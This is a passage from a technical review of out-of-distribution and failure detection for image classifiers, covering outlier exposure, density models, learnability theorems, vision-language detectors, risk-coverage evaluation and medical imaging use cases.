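They found the same problem in text. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was right 96% of the time on its own test data. The confidence scores missed about 95% of sentence pairs in a collection based on image captions, and 83% to 88% of pairs in one based on Wikipedia questions. But the caption collection uses the same task and the same three possible answers, so the model may have answered many of those pairs correctly, in which case missing them would do no harm.

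### Repairs that keep the classifier

Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar images to the training data and teaches the network to be unsure about them. The network minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\,\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\,\ell\big(f(x'), u\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts. Li and colleagues trained a classifier of small photographs in this way, with pictures of other everyday things as the outliers. It became better at detecting most collections of new classes. It did not become better at detecting handwritten digits, probably because they look so unlike the outlier photographs.

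The method also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on noisy, blurred or otherwise altered pictures of the known classes, because the network had learned to give uncertain predictions for a wide range of images. A hospital using it could get better warnings about unknown conditions but worse diagnoses after buying a new scanner.

Another idea is to give the network an extra class for everything else. Li's group trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This method works when the unfamiliar inputs have something in common and the developer knows what it is, but on the road they tend to be different each time.

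Ensembles and Bayesian methods replace the single network with many plausible ones, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of unfamiliarity. The uncertainty of their averaged prediction splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{average within each network}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

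Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and $\theta$ is the settings of one network. The disagreement reflects doubt about which network is right, and that doubt shrinks as training data accumulate, whether or not unfamiliar inputs exist. Li's group confirmed this with a Bayesian last layer that sorted airplanes, dogs and trucks. As it learned from more familiar images, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar ones, until it did about as badly as an ordinary network. The benefit should therefore be greatest where data are scarce.

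Some methods combine features with logits in the hope that one will catch unfamiliar inputs the other misses. Adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Virtual-logit matching, a more elaborate combination, did not consistently beat the separate scores either. Combining the two does not help when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have overlapping features.

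Larger networks and more training data reduce the error, but slowly, and they have not removed it. With the softmax score, a medium-sized network trained only on ImageNet missed 77% of ImageNet-OOD and 66% of Textures. The largest model in the study, from Meta's DINOv2 family of image models trained on internet-scale data, missed 56% and 48%. Even with that model's richer features, the linear oracle fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, and the actual detectors did worse than the oracle.

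### Why a model of the data itself can fail

Another approach is to train a generative model instead of a classifier. The model estimates $p_F(x)$, the probability density of familiar inputs, and inputs with low density count as unfamiliar. However, the optimal rule in the previous section used the ratio $p_U(x)/p_F(x)$, and a model of familiar data estimates only the denominator.

A more accurate model of the familiar data can be a worse detector, as a small example from Li and colleagues shows. Familiar inputs are single numbers from $N(0,1)$ and unfamiliar ones come from $N(2,1)$. A perfect density model scores −2 and +2 as equally unfamiliar, although almost all the unfamiliar numbers are positive, and its AUROC is about 86%. A badly wrong model that places the familiar numbers far below zero scores larger numbers as less familiar and reaches 92%, the best possible.

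With images, a density model can even rate unfamiliar inputs as *more* probable than familiar ones, and several research groups have seen trained models do so. A calculation shows how a model can be exactly right about the familiar data and still do this. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of $d = 3{,}072$ numbers. Suppose that in familiar images these numbers are independent draws from $N(0,1)$. The log density of an image is then

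$$\log p_F(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \text{constant}.$$

For a familiar image the sum is close to 3,072. Unfamiliar images that are blander, with half the variance, have a sum close to 1,536. Their log density is therefore higher by about 768, and the detector ranks practically all of them as more familiar than the familiar images. The single most probable image is a uniform grey one with every number at zero, yet no familiar image looks like it. Almost all familiar images lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from that grey image, because there are vastly more possible images at that distance than close to it.

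An obvious fix is to flag untypical images even if their density is high, but the result depends on which property is used to define "typical". The grey image is extremely untypical if the detector measures distance from the centre, but ordinary if it measures the average of the 3,072 numbers, which is near zero in familiar images too.

Real generative models have further weaknesses. Normalizing flows, which compute an exact density for each image, tend to pick up correlations between neighbouring pixels instead of what the picture shows. When Li's group trained flows of several sizes on photographs of faces, detection of other pictures first improved and then worsened as the fit to the faces got better. They also tested a diffusion model (the type behind many image generators) trained on ImageNet. It did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, because it could often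 reconstruct a noisy texture accurately without having trained on one.

### What theory says can be learned

These failures could mean that nobody has found the right method yet, or that none exists. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study this question mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* In their setting, a learning algorithm trains only on labelled examples from known classes, then has to classify new inputs from those classes and flag everything else. They call detection learnable for a given family of situations if a single algorithm works in all of them. Its expected loss must approach the best its type of model can achieve as the number of training examples grows, at a rate fixed in advance for the whole family.

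They show that this requires a certain condition. Let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the expected loss of a detector $h$ on familiar inputs, $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ its expected loss on unfamiliar ones, and $\pi$ the base rate. For every $\pi$, the lowest achievable loss must satisfy

$$\inf_h \big[(1-\pi)R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi R_{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-\pi)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

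The algorithm has no information about the base rate $\pi$, so its detector has the same error rates whatever $\pi$ is, and its expected loss plotted against $\pi$ is a straight line. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, the best detector depends on the base rate. It should accept everything if unfamiliar inputs never occur and flag everything if all inputs are unfamiliar. At base rates in between, even the best detector makes mistakes, so the lowest achievable loss is not a straight line and no single detector can match it at every base rate. This applies to the clinic in the worked example.

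It follows that no algorithm can succeed in all situations. Ruling out overlap is not enough either. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable over all non-overlapping situations if the type of model meets three conditions:

- For every possible input, some detector of that type flags it.
- The number of inputs that a detector accepts has no upper limit.
- The VC dimension is finite.

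The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that models of a given type can sort into two groups in every possible way. It is finite for ordinary neural networks, which in standard learning theory means that they can learn to classify inputs given enough training examples. This guarantee doesn't extend to detecting unfamiliar inputs, because those may lie anywhere the training examples left empty.

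If familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap but can otherwise be anything, a large enough fully connected network, or a detector that uses the softmax or energy score on top of one, can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the guarantee holds only with enough examples. It has little practical value because there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per value.

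The positive results need stronger assumptions. If only a finite number of familiar distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a single detector can come arbitrarily close to the best result on familiar inputs and on every possible kind of unfamiliar input at once. Detection is also learnable for far-OOD inputs if a minimum gap separates them from the familiar ones. Fang's group show that the nearest-neighbour method then converges on the best result, provided that the inputs fill a closed and bounded region and the known classes are learnable. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with familiar ones, in which case the impossibility results can apply. Fang's group leave open whether near-OOD detection is feasible.

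In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend these theorems to AUROC, which does not depend on the base rate, and find similar impossibilities. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Azeem and colleagues' results on handwritten digits agree with this. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 97% against Japanese characters but only 49% when the researchers raised the contrast of the digits.

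Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They let the number of examples needed depend on the situation instead of fixing it. A detector still can't always be learned just because familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, but it can if there is a minimum gap between them or if either distribution is smooth enough. Their method rejects any input that could be unfamiliar in some situation that fits the training data. When the developer knows the size of the gap, this means accepting whatever lies within that distance of a training example, which is close to what nearest-neighbour detectors already do. They suggest that detectors may perform well in practice because benchmark data have these properties. If so, good benchmark results are weak evidence of how detectors handle inputs without a clear gap, such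 as the fracture X-ray.

The theorems imply that familiar data alone is not enough to estimate the probability that an input comes from elsewhere without further assumptions. Li's group argue that methods should try to estimate this probability, and that detection is not fundamentally difficult because a dog is plainly different from a car or a truck. But people can tell dogs from trucks because they have seen both, which suggests building a detector on a model trained on far more than the classes in its task.

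### Detectors built on vision-language models

Vision-language models such as OpenAI's CLIP provide such a basis. They have an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on hundreds of millions of captioned images (*Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Both encoders produce vectors in the same space, so a picture of a dog lies near the word "dog". To build a classifier, a user lists the class names, and the model picks the name closest to the picture. A detector of this kind needs no training images from the user's task, so researchers call it zero-shot.

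*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists several ways of turning this into a detector. Maximum concept matching measures how well the picture fits the known class names. CLIPN adds negated descriptions, in effect asking whether the picture shows *no* dog. NegLabel, a widely used method, compares the known names with a long list of other words, the negative labels. In simplified form its score is

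$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(v,\, n_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{i} e^{\cos(v,\, c_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j} e^{\cos(v,\, n_j)/\tau}},$$

where $v$ is the vector of the picture, $c_i$ are the vectors of the known class names, $n_j$ are those of the negative labels, and $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026), the researchers follow earlier work in using 10,000 negative labels and phrases of the form "The nice dog." They set $\tau$ to 0.01, at which a label that fits better by 0.03 counts about twenty times as much.

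*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports these results for NegLabel with a large CLIP model and the 1,000 ImageNet classes as familiar:

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 99.71 | 1.12 |
| SUN (scenes) | 95.68 | 21.84 |
| Places (scenes) | 93.15 | 31.79 |
| Textures | 90.55 | 40.46 |
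| Average | 94.77 | 23.80 |

The paper claims even better results for its own method. On Textures, the softmax score of a CLIP model of similar size missed 54% in the tests by Li's group, so negative labels appear to help, although the two studies prepared their models differently. The detector with negative labels did very well on iNaturalist, but at the same threshold it missed 36 times as many textures. The four collections also do not include ImageNet-OOD, on which Li's group found the largest errors.

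Negative labels are a form of outlier exposure that uses words instead of pictures. Words are much easier to collect, and adding them does not involve retraining the model, so the model should not lose accuracy on altered pictures of known classes. The method still depends on the list containing a word close to the unfamiliar input, and on the model connecting that word with what the camera or scanner shows.

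### Unfamiliar to whom?

When a model has trained on a large part of the internet, it is no longer clear which inputs are out of distribution. Li and colleagues found this problem when comparing 54 networks. More accurate networks generally detected unfamiliar images better, but among the best ones the pretraining data made a large difference. Some had first trained on ImageNet's parent collection, the source of the ImageNet-OOD pictures, so they had already trained on the classes used as new ones in the test. Their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply, while their accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed.

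Nobody outside OpenAI can check what CLIP saw in training, because the company has not released the training images. The 1.12% on iNaturalist may partly reflect the many captioned plants and animals on the web. The test may then measure how well a detector recognises things the user left off the list, rather than how it handles things its model has never seen. That is useful when the unfamiliar inputs are common objects in the wrong place, but it is little evidence of how the detector would handle a disease or road hazard that is new to everyone.

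Such a detector in effect replaces the training distribution with the list of class names, and checks whether the picture fits one of those names better than it fits other words. This defines semantic shift clearly even when the training data are secret, but it does not address covariate shift. A badly exposed photograph of a dog still fits the word "dog" best, whether or not the model can classify it reliably.

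Safety engineers have another reference point, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions for which the designers have specified the system. Hodge and colleagues distinguish it from what the model has learned. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a European car's sign reader. A European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the domain but may still be unfamiliar to the model. Conversely, a web-trained model may recognise Chinese signs well even though nobody has tested the car on Chinese roads. The designers can write down the limits of the domain without seeing the pretraining data, so the domain is a clearer target for a detector than what the model has learned.

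Someone still has to decide which differences from the training data a detector should flag. Li's group imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that tracks breeds will treat every dog as far less familiar than any cat. That distinction is useless to a user who wants warnings about other animals. Benchmark designers face the same decision. *OODBench* (2026), which tests large vision-language models, uses an automated procedure to decide which data count as out-of-distribution.

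### What a partial filter is worth

A detector can be useful without being perfect. Garov and Chaudhuri observe that detection works reasonably well in practice, and both the iNaturalist result and the theorems on far-OOD inputs support this. Li's objection that a score is an answer to the wrong question matters less when the two questions usually have the same answer.

Under the cost rule from the previous section, this reply holds if a miss is bad enough compared with a false alarm. Suppose that 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, a detector raises false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs, and correct alarms have no downside. A detector that misses 23.8% of unfamiliar inputs, the NegLabel average, is better than no detector if a miss is more than about 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm. For the softmax score in Li's tests, which missed two-thirds of unfamiliar images, the ratio must exceed about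 15. In medicine and driving, many misses could easily be that much worse than a false alarm.

The calculation assumes that the inputs in use resemble those in the benchmark. In the clinic example, a threshold with 5% false alarms missed about 1% of scans that looked nothing like the training data and 74% of subtle near-OOD scans. If 90 of the clinic's 100 unfamiliar scans look nothing like the training data and 10 are near-OOD, the detector misses about 8. If the proportions are reversed, it misses about 67.

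## Would a perfect detector make the system safe?

Suppose an OOD detector never missed an unfamiliar input and never raised a false alarm. A clinic uses it on 10,000 scans. In 100 of them, the patient has a condition for which the diagnostic model has no label, so the model gets all 100 wrong. The detector stops those errors. The model is right on 95% of the other 9,900 scans, and the detector lets through the remaining 495 errors, 83% of the total. Raising the model's accuracy on familiar scans from 95% to 96% would remove 99 errors, almost as many as the perfect detector.

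With a base rate $\pi$ of unseen classes and an error rate $e$ on familiar inputs, the perfect detector catches this share of the errors:

$$\text{share caught} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,e}$$

In the clinic, a perfect detector would catch 17% of the model's errors. If the model were right on 99.9% of familiar scans, that share would be 91%, so a perfect detector is most useful when the model rarely makes errors on familiar scans.

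### A simulated perfect detector

Guérin and colleagues ran this thought experiment on real networks. Their set-up resembled the one in Dang's experiment on thresholds. They used three collections of small images, two network designs and nine unfamiliar test sets per collection (new classes, covariate shifts and adversarial attacks), for a total of 54 scenarios. They knew where every image came from, so they could simulate a perfect detector and count how many of the network's errors it caught.

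Even with new classes, a perfect detector caught less than 93% of the errors in the median scenario. It discarded no correct answers there, because the networks could not classify any of those inputs correctly. With covariate shifts and attacks, it caught a smaller share of the errors and also discarded many correct answers, because the networks still recognised many of the altered images.

The 93% is far higher than the clinic's 17%, but the difference may come mostly from the mix of test images. If familiar and unfamiliar images were equally common, 93% would correspond to a network that is wrong on about 7.5% of familiar images. If only 1% of images were unfamiliar, a perfect detector would catch only 12% of that network's errors. Guérin's figure therefore shows that a perfect detector leaves some errors uncaught, but not how many it would leave in a hospital.

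The group also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the goal was to detect the networks' errors or unfamiliar images. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, records the range of feature values in the training images of each class and raises an alarm when a new image falls outside those ranges. It caught the largest share of errors but not of unfamiliar images, so a developer who chose a monitor from an OOD benchmark could easily pass over the one that catches the most errors.

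### Where does "in-distribution" end?

A perfect detector also needs a defined boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. Guérin's group steadily brightened one network's test photographs and measured its accuracy. The last two columns below show the consequences of putting 1,000 images at each brightness on one side of the boundary or the other.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Correct answers lost if the detector flags them all | Errors let through if it accepts them all |
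|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% | 937 | 63 |
| 2 | 80.4% | 804 | 196 |
| 3 | 55.2% | 552 | 448 |
| 4 | 37.9% | 379 | 621 |

The images don't determine which row is the first unfamiliar one. At factor 2, a detector that flags everything blocks four correct answers for each error, but at factor 4 it blocks more errors than correct answers. New classes have a clearer boundary, though not a perfectly sharp one, because a photograph of a dog can be so overexposed that people disagree about whether it still shows a dog.

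*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) describes a model that estimates an aircraft's position from pictures of the runway. One picture, unlike any in the training data, has an eagle in the corner. Strictly speaking, it could not have come from the training distribution, but the model should still handle it well. Listing the permitted conditions (clear sky, a certain altitude, so many minutes from dusk) doesn't fully specify which pictures the model will handle correctly either, because someone can always add another condition, and a picture that meets them all may still lead to an error.

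Valentin concludes that "out-of-distribution" is often a misnomer and redefines it by how reliable the model is. An input counts as in-distribution if it has a correct answer and if many versions of the model, trained with different random seeds or settings, give similar predictions and sound estimates of their own uncertainty. This definition at least concerns something the user cares about. However, as Valentin acknowledges, models with a similar structure can agree on a wrong answer far from the training data, so agreement doesn't prove that the answer is right.

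In medical imaging, too, an unfamiliar scan does not always lead to a wrong prediction. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict patients' survival, measured how much performance fell when scans were acquired differently. For one outcome, three of the changes reduced performance at least 30 times as much as a change in slice thickness, which made almost no difference. A detector that perfectly recognised the new slice thickness would therefore interrupt the clinic with alarms about scans that the model handles almost as well as before.

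### Making the model's errors the target

Guérin's group propose to drop the boundary and ask the monitor to flag the inputs that the model gets wrong. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, the model's scope is

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

and a perfect monitor raises an alarm on everything outside it. They call this out-of-model-scope detection, and other researchers call it failure detection. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) spells out the consequences. The monitor should accept correct answers even after a covariate shift, and reject wrong answers on familiar inputs, wrong answers after a covariate shift, and every answer on a new class.

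Developers can measure success at this task exactly, because they need only labelled test data and the model's answers. But retraining changes which inputs the model gets wrong, so developers have to test the monitor again after every update.

Changing the target also changes how a monitor should be built. One of Guérin's networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. An ordinary OOD detector treats those images as familiar and therefore safe. When the researchers removed misclassified training images before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%. The share of alarms that were correct rounded to 68% in both cases, although a statistical test found a slight fall.

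### Risk and coverage

A model that can withhold its answer performs selective prediction. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, describe the two quantities that matter. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. With a confidence score $g(x)$, a threshold $\tau$ and $N$ inputs,

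$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\#\{g(x_i) \geq \tau\}}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\#\{\text{wrong and } g(x_i) \geq \tau\}}{\#\{g(x_i) \geq \tau\}}.$$

Here a high score means high confidence, so the monitor raises an alarm when the score falls below the threshold. The risk-coverage curve plots risk, the error rate among the answers given, against coverage, the share of inputs answered, for every threshold. If the score is useful, withholding more answers lowers both risk and coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that risk can also be defined with losses other than right or wrong, which matters for tasks such as labelling every pixel of an image.

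Suppose an imperfect error monitor scores the clinic's 10,000 scans, and its scores follow $N(2,1)$ on the 9,405 scans the model gets right and $N(0,1)$ on the 595 it gets wrong. The AUROC is then 92%, as in the earlier example, but here it measures how well the monitor tells right answers from wrong ones.

| Monitor | Answers withheld | Coverage | Errors left | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
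| None | 0 | 100% | 595 | 5.95% |
| Perfect OOD detector | 100 | 99% | 495 | 5.0% |
| Imperfect error monitor, strict threshold | 100 | 99% | 506 | 5.1% |
| The same, 5% false alarms | 850 | 91.5% | 215 | 2.3% |
| The same, 16% false alarms | 1,993 | 80.1% | 94 | 1.2% |
| Perfect error monitor | 595 | 94.05% | 0 | 0% |

When each withholds 100 answers, the imperfect error monitor does almost as well as the perfect OOD detector. The clinic can lower the risk further by having the error monitor withhold more answers, but the perfect OOD detector has nothing left to flag. The assumed AUROC is realistic for ordinary errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reports AUROCs between 87% and 94% for the softmax score of ordinary networks on familiar test images from six collections.

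To compare scores without fixing a threshold, Jaeger's group used the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. Traub and colleagues later found that a few confident errors dominate this average, because the denominator of the selective risk is small at low coverage. In one test, a method with worse accuracy and a worse ranking did better on this measure because its rival had made a few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled pictures.

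Their corrected measure divides the accepted errors by all $N$ inputs instead. With accuracy $A$, and with AUROC measuring how well the score separates right from wrong answers, the new area is

$$(1-\text{AUROC})\,A\,(1-A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-A)^2.$$

The formula's result improves with either a better score or a better model. In the clinic the result is 0.62%, and a perfect score would lower it to 0.18%. On five of six collections, the correction changed which three methods ranked highest.

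### Which scores find the errors?

Jaeger's group built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, to bring together research on OOD detection, misclassification, uncertainty and selective prediction. Researchers in these fields claimed the same goal but tested their methods separately. The group compared 13 confidence scores on familiar images, new varieties of known classes (such as a breed of ape absent from training), 15 kinds of image damage at five strengths, and new classes both close to and far from the training classes. For the new-class tests, they left out the model's errors on familiar images so these would not obscure the result.

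None of the more elaborate methods beat the maximum softmax probability across the whole range. Methods from OOD detection did best on new classes far from the training data, but their advantage was less consistent on classes closer to it. On covariate shifts, softmax usually did much better.

Results for CAMELYON-17, a collection of biomedical images, show how much the choice of score can matter. The researchers used a vision transformer, a type of neural network, pretrained on ImageNet. After a shift within the known classes, the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds, was 6.3% with the softmax score and 9.5% with the Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis did better when they tested a classifier of small photographs on new classes very different from the known ones, with an error rate of 18.5% against 20.8% for softmax.

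Both results fit what the scores measure. A familiar image that lies between two classes may be close to many training images, so a distance-based detector accepts it. Its softmax score is low because the classifier splits the probability between two labels, and classifiers often make ordinary mistakes on such images. An image far from every class may still get a high softmax score for one label, and then the distance is the better warning.

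The softmax score also suffers from a rounding problem that is easy to fix. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, very confident probabilities round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On one dataset of small photographs, this rounding alone reduced a transformer's AUROC for separating right and wrong answers from 94.9% to 85.9%. Jaeger's group recommend using 64-bit arithmetic or rescaling the logits first.

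Later work supports the result for ordinary errors, but the results for unfamiliar inputs are more mixed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested 22 scores under the FD-Shifts protocol, using both the original area measure and the corrected one. Scores based on class probabilities were still best at separating right from wrong answers on familiar images, for both older convolutional networks and transformers. For unfamiliar images, the best scores depended on the network and on how much the images differed from the familiar ones. With convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit did well on classes similar to the familiar ones, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the difference grew. With transformers, most of the leading scores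 measured how badly a simplified description of the familiar features reconstructs the new ones.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used the geometry of a new network's features to predict a shortlist of scores that would work well for it, without any unfamiliar data. This worked when they moved from one convolutional network to a closely related one. On transformers and a wider set of ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

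The medical evidence is also mixed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one medical benchmark in which no score beat softmax across all sources of failure, and another, devoted to OOD detection, in which scores based on features did best. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that elaborate scores have rarely beaten simple ones at finding a model's errors. The softmax score is therefore a sensible default for finding errors, but some medical models have no equivalent. *CURE-OOD* found that the energy score failed on survival models because they gave unfamiliar scans larger logits. In these models, larger logits mean a higher predicted risk, but they also lower the energy score, so the scans looked familiar.

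### When the model overlooks a person

A classifier always gives an answer, and the monitor can check the classifier's confidence in it. Software that finds people in camera images can miss a person and return nothing for them, which leaves the monitor no answer to check.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor for this case. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on about 64,000 photographs in which people had already been marked, and labelled a photograph unsafe if YOLOv8 missed anyone in it. The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with a description of the same photograph from DINO, a general-purpose image model. Two small networks convert these into two vectors of 64 numbers each, and are trained to make the vectors point in the same direction for safe photographs and in different directions for unsafe ones.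 The monitor raises an alarm when the angle between the vectors is large.

The test used 2,693 other photographs, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms. Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. In the photographs that the new monitor accepted, YOLOv8 found 84.5%. Three OOD methods had been fitted to photographs in which YOLOv8 missed nobody. In the photographs that these methods accepted, YOLOv8 found only 65.1% to 65.5% of the people, hardly better than if photographs had been rejected at random. The methods' AUROC for telling safe from unsafe photographs was between 52% and 54%. Most of the people YOLOv8 missed were evidently in photographs that looked ordinary.

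The comparison gives the new monitor an advantage, because it was trained on examples of failure and the OOD methods were not. A simpler classifier trained on the same labels, but using only DINO's features, reached 69.1%, so the labels alone do not explain the gain. The monitor also has to run a second large model on every image, which may take too long in a moving car.

The advantage was smaller on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar conditions, five of them artistic styles such as cartoons and tattoos, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The nearest-neighbour method averaged 32.8%, and two of the OOD methods beat the new monitor on sketches. The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for unfamiliar images, but its table gives 34.2%. The monitor learned from known failures and mostly could not recognise new ones.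 Cartoons test this ability even though they matter little for driving.

### What error labels cannot cover

That result is the best argument for keeping unfamiliarity as a target. Developers can't label the model's errors on inputs that nobody has foreseen. A monitor trained on known errors learns to recognise those errors, and a test set of known errors measures only how well it recognises similar ones. Valentin requires developers to build an OOD detector without any labelled unfamiliar examples, which keeps them from tuning it to the unfamiliar inputs they happened to think of.

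Guérin's group partly answers this objection by recommending that tests of error detection include unfamiliar inputs, which few do. This makes the tests broader, but developers still choose the inputs.

If an input belongs to a new class, none of the model's labels can be right, so recognising the input as new is enough to know that the answer is wrong, without any knowledge of how the model fails. This isn't true after a covariate shift, when the model may still be right four times in five.

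Flagging unfamiliar inputs also helps to reveal drift, a gradual or sudden change in the inputs. Guérin's group mention the rate of OOD inputs over time as a possible sign of falling performance. Even a detector that is poor at judging single scans can be good at this. Suppose a clinic processes 500 scans a day and the detector has a 5% false alarm rate. The clinic expects about 25 alarms a day, give or take 5. It then switches to a new scanner, and the detector flags 20% of the new images. The detector misses the other 80%, but the clinic now gets about 100 alarms a day, far more than chance would explain. The count is available the same day, whereas confirmed diagnoses, which would show whether the model was wrong, can take months.

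The clinic still can't tell from a jump in alarms whether the model is making more errors. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which tests ways to detect harmful shift in batches of tabular data, notes that a standard test on a model's features can respond to changes that never affect the labels. The clinic also can't tell from the scores what has changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared detector scores for several kinds of unfamiliar image. Each kind was easy to tell from the familiar images, but the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily. The clinic would have to check a sample of the new scans by hand to find out whether it is dealing with a harmless change of settings or a failing model.

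### Choosing a target for each job

Detecting the model's errors is better than detecting unfamiliar inputs when deciding whether to release a particular answer, because a wrong answer on an ordinary scan harms the patient as much as one on a strange scan. Tracking the rate of unfamiliar inputs is more practical for monitoring a whole stream, provided that someone investigates when the rate rises.

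New classes justify a second score alongside the error monitor. At 5% false alarms, the clinic's monitor would miss 36 of the 100 unseen cases if it detected errors on unseen conditions as reliably as ordinary errors. It may miss closer to 67, because the softmax score missed 66.5% of unfamiliar images at a similar threshold in tests by Li's group. A perfect OOD detector would catch all 100 with very few extra interruptions. Franc's optimal rule combines two scores for the same reason.

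Even then, about 179 of the original 595 errors would go undetected. These errors occur on familiar scans where the model's confidence score is high, so another OOD detector would not find them. Catching them requires a better model or a check that does not depend on the model.

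## What do the two errors cost in medical diagnosis?

The rule for setting a threshold needs one figure for the harm of a missed detection and one for the harm of a false alarm. A hospital can't supply a single pair of figures because it may want a detector for three jobs, and the two errors affect the patient differently in each. The jobs are rejecting the wrong kind of image, detecting that a scanner, stain or protocol has changed, and detecting a disease for which the model has no label. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division in earlier work. It covers 14 datasets and 24 methods, making it the largest comparison of detectors for medical images discussed in this report.

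| Job | What a missed detection can lead to | What a false alarm can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the wrong kind of image | A result for a picture that never showed the organ, so disease goes untreated | A repeat picture, or a second trip if the patient has left |
| Notice a changed scanner, stain or protocol | Extra wrong diagnoses, day after day | Loss of the tool for everyone examined on the new equipment, even if it still works |
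| Notice a disease without a label | A confident wrong diagnosis, then delayed or wrong treatment | More tests, a referral and a wait, for a condition the model had identified correctly |

### The wrong kind of image

Doctors use fundus photographs, which show the retina at the back of the eye, to look for damage from diabetes (diabetic retinopathy). Photographs of the outer eye, and even chest X-rays, sometimes get into the queue by mistake, and a retina model will compute a probability of disease for them too. If the detector misses such an image and the probability is low, a patient with retinopathy may go home with an all-clear based on a picture that doesn't show the retina. A false alarm does much less harm, as long as the patient is still there and the nurse can take another photograph.

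This job can also be very easy. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, used about 61,000 public images to test two ways of separating fundus photographs from other images. Both a neural network and a set of decision trees had an AUROC of 100%. The decision trees used 39 simple measurements, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark.

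At the lowest resolution, the trees took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and the network took 183, including the time to load the model and the image. The paper presents this difference as a reason to prefer the trees, but a clinic's server could keep the model in memory. After loading, the network took 10 milliseconds and the trees took 16.

The near-perfect scores also need some qualification. Both classifiers learned from labelled examples of wrong images, including brain scans, dental pictures and endoscopy, so the test did not require them to recognise unforeseen kinds of image. According to the paper, the external test images played no part in training, but it also lists two of the four external collections among the training collections. Because 96% of the external images were not fundus photographs, the overall accuracy of 99.9% is a poor guide to how often a patient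 would need a second photograph. That accuracy allows about 15 errors, and if all of them fell on the 597 genuine fundus photographs, 2.5% of those would need repeating. Still, a clinic can foresee most of the wrong pictures it will receive, so training on examples makes sense for this job.

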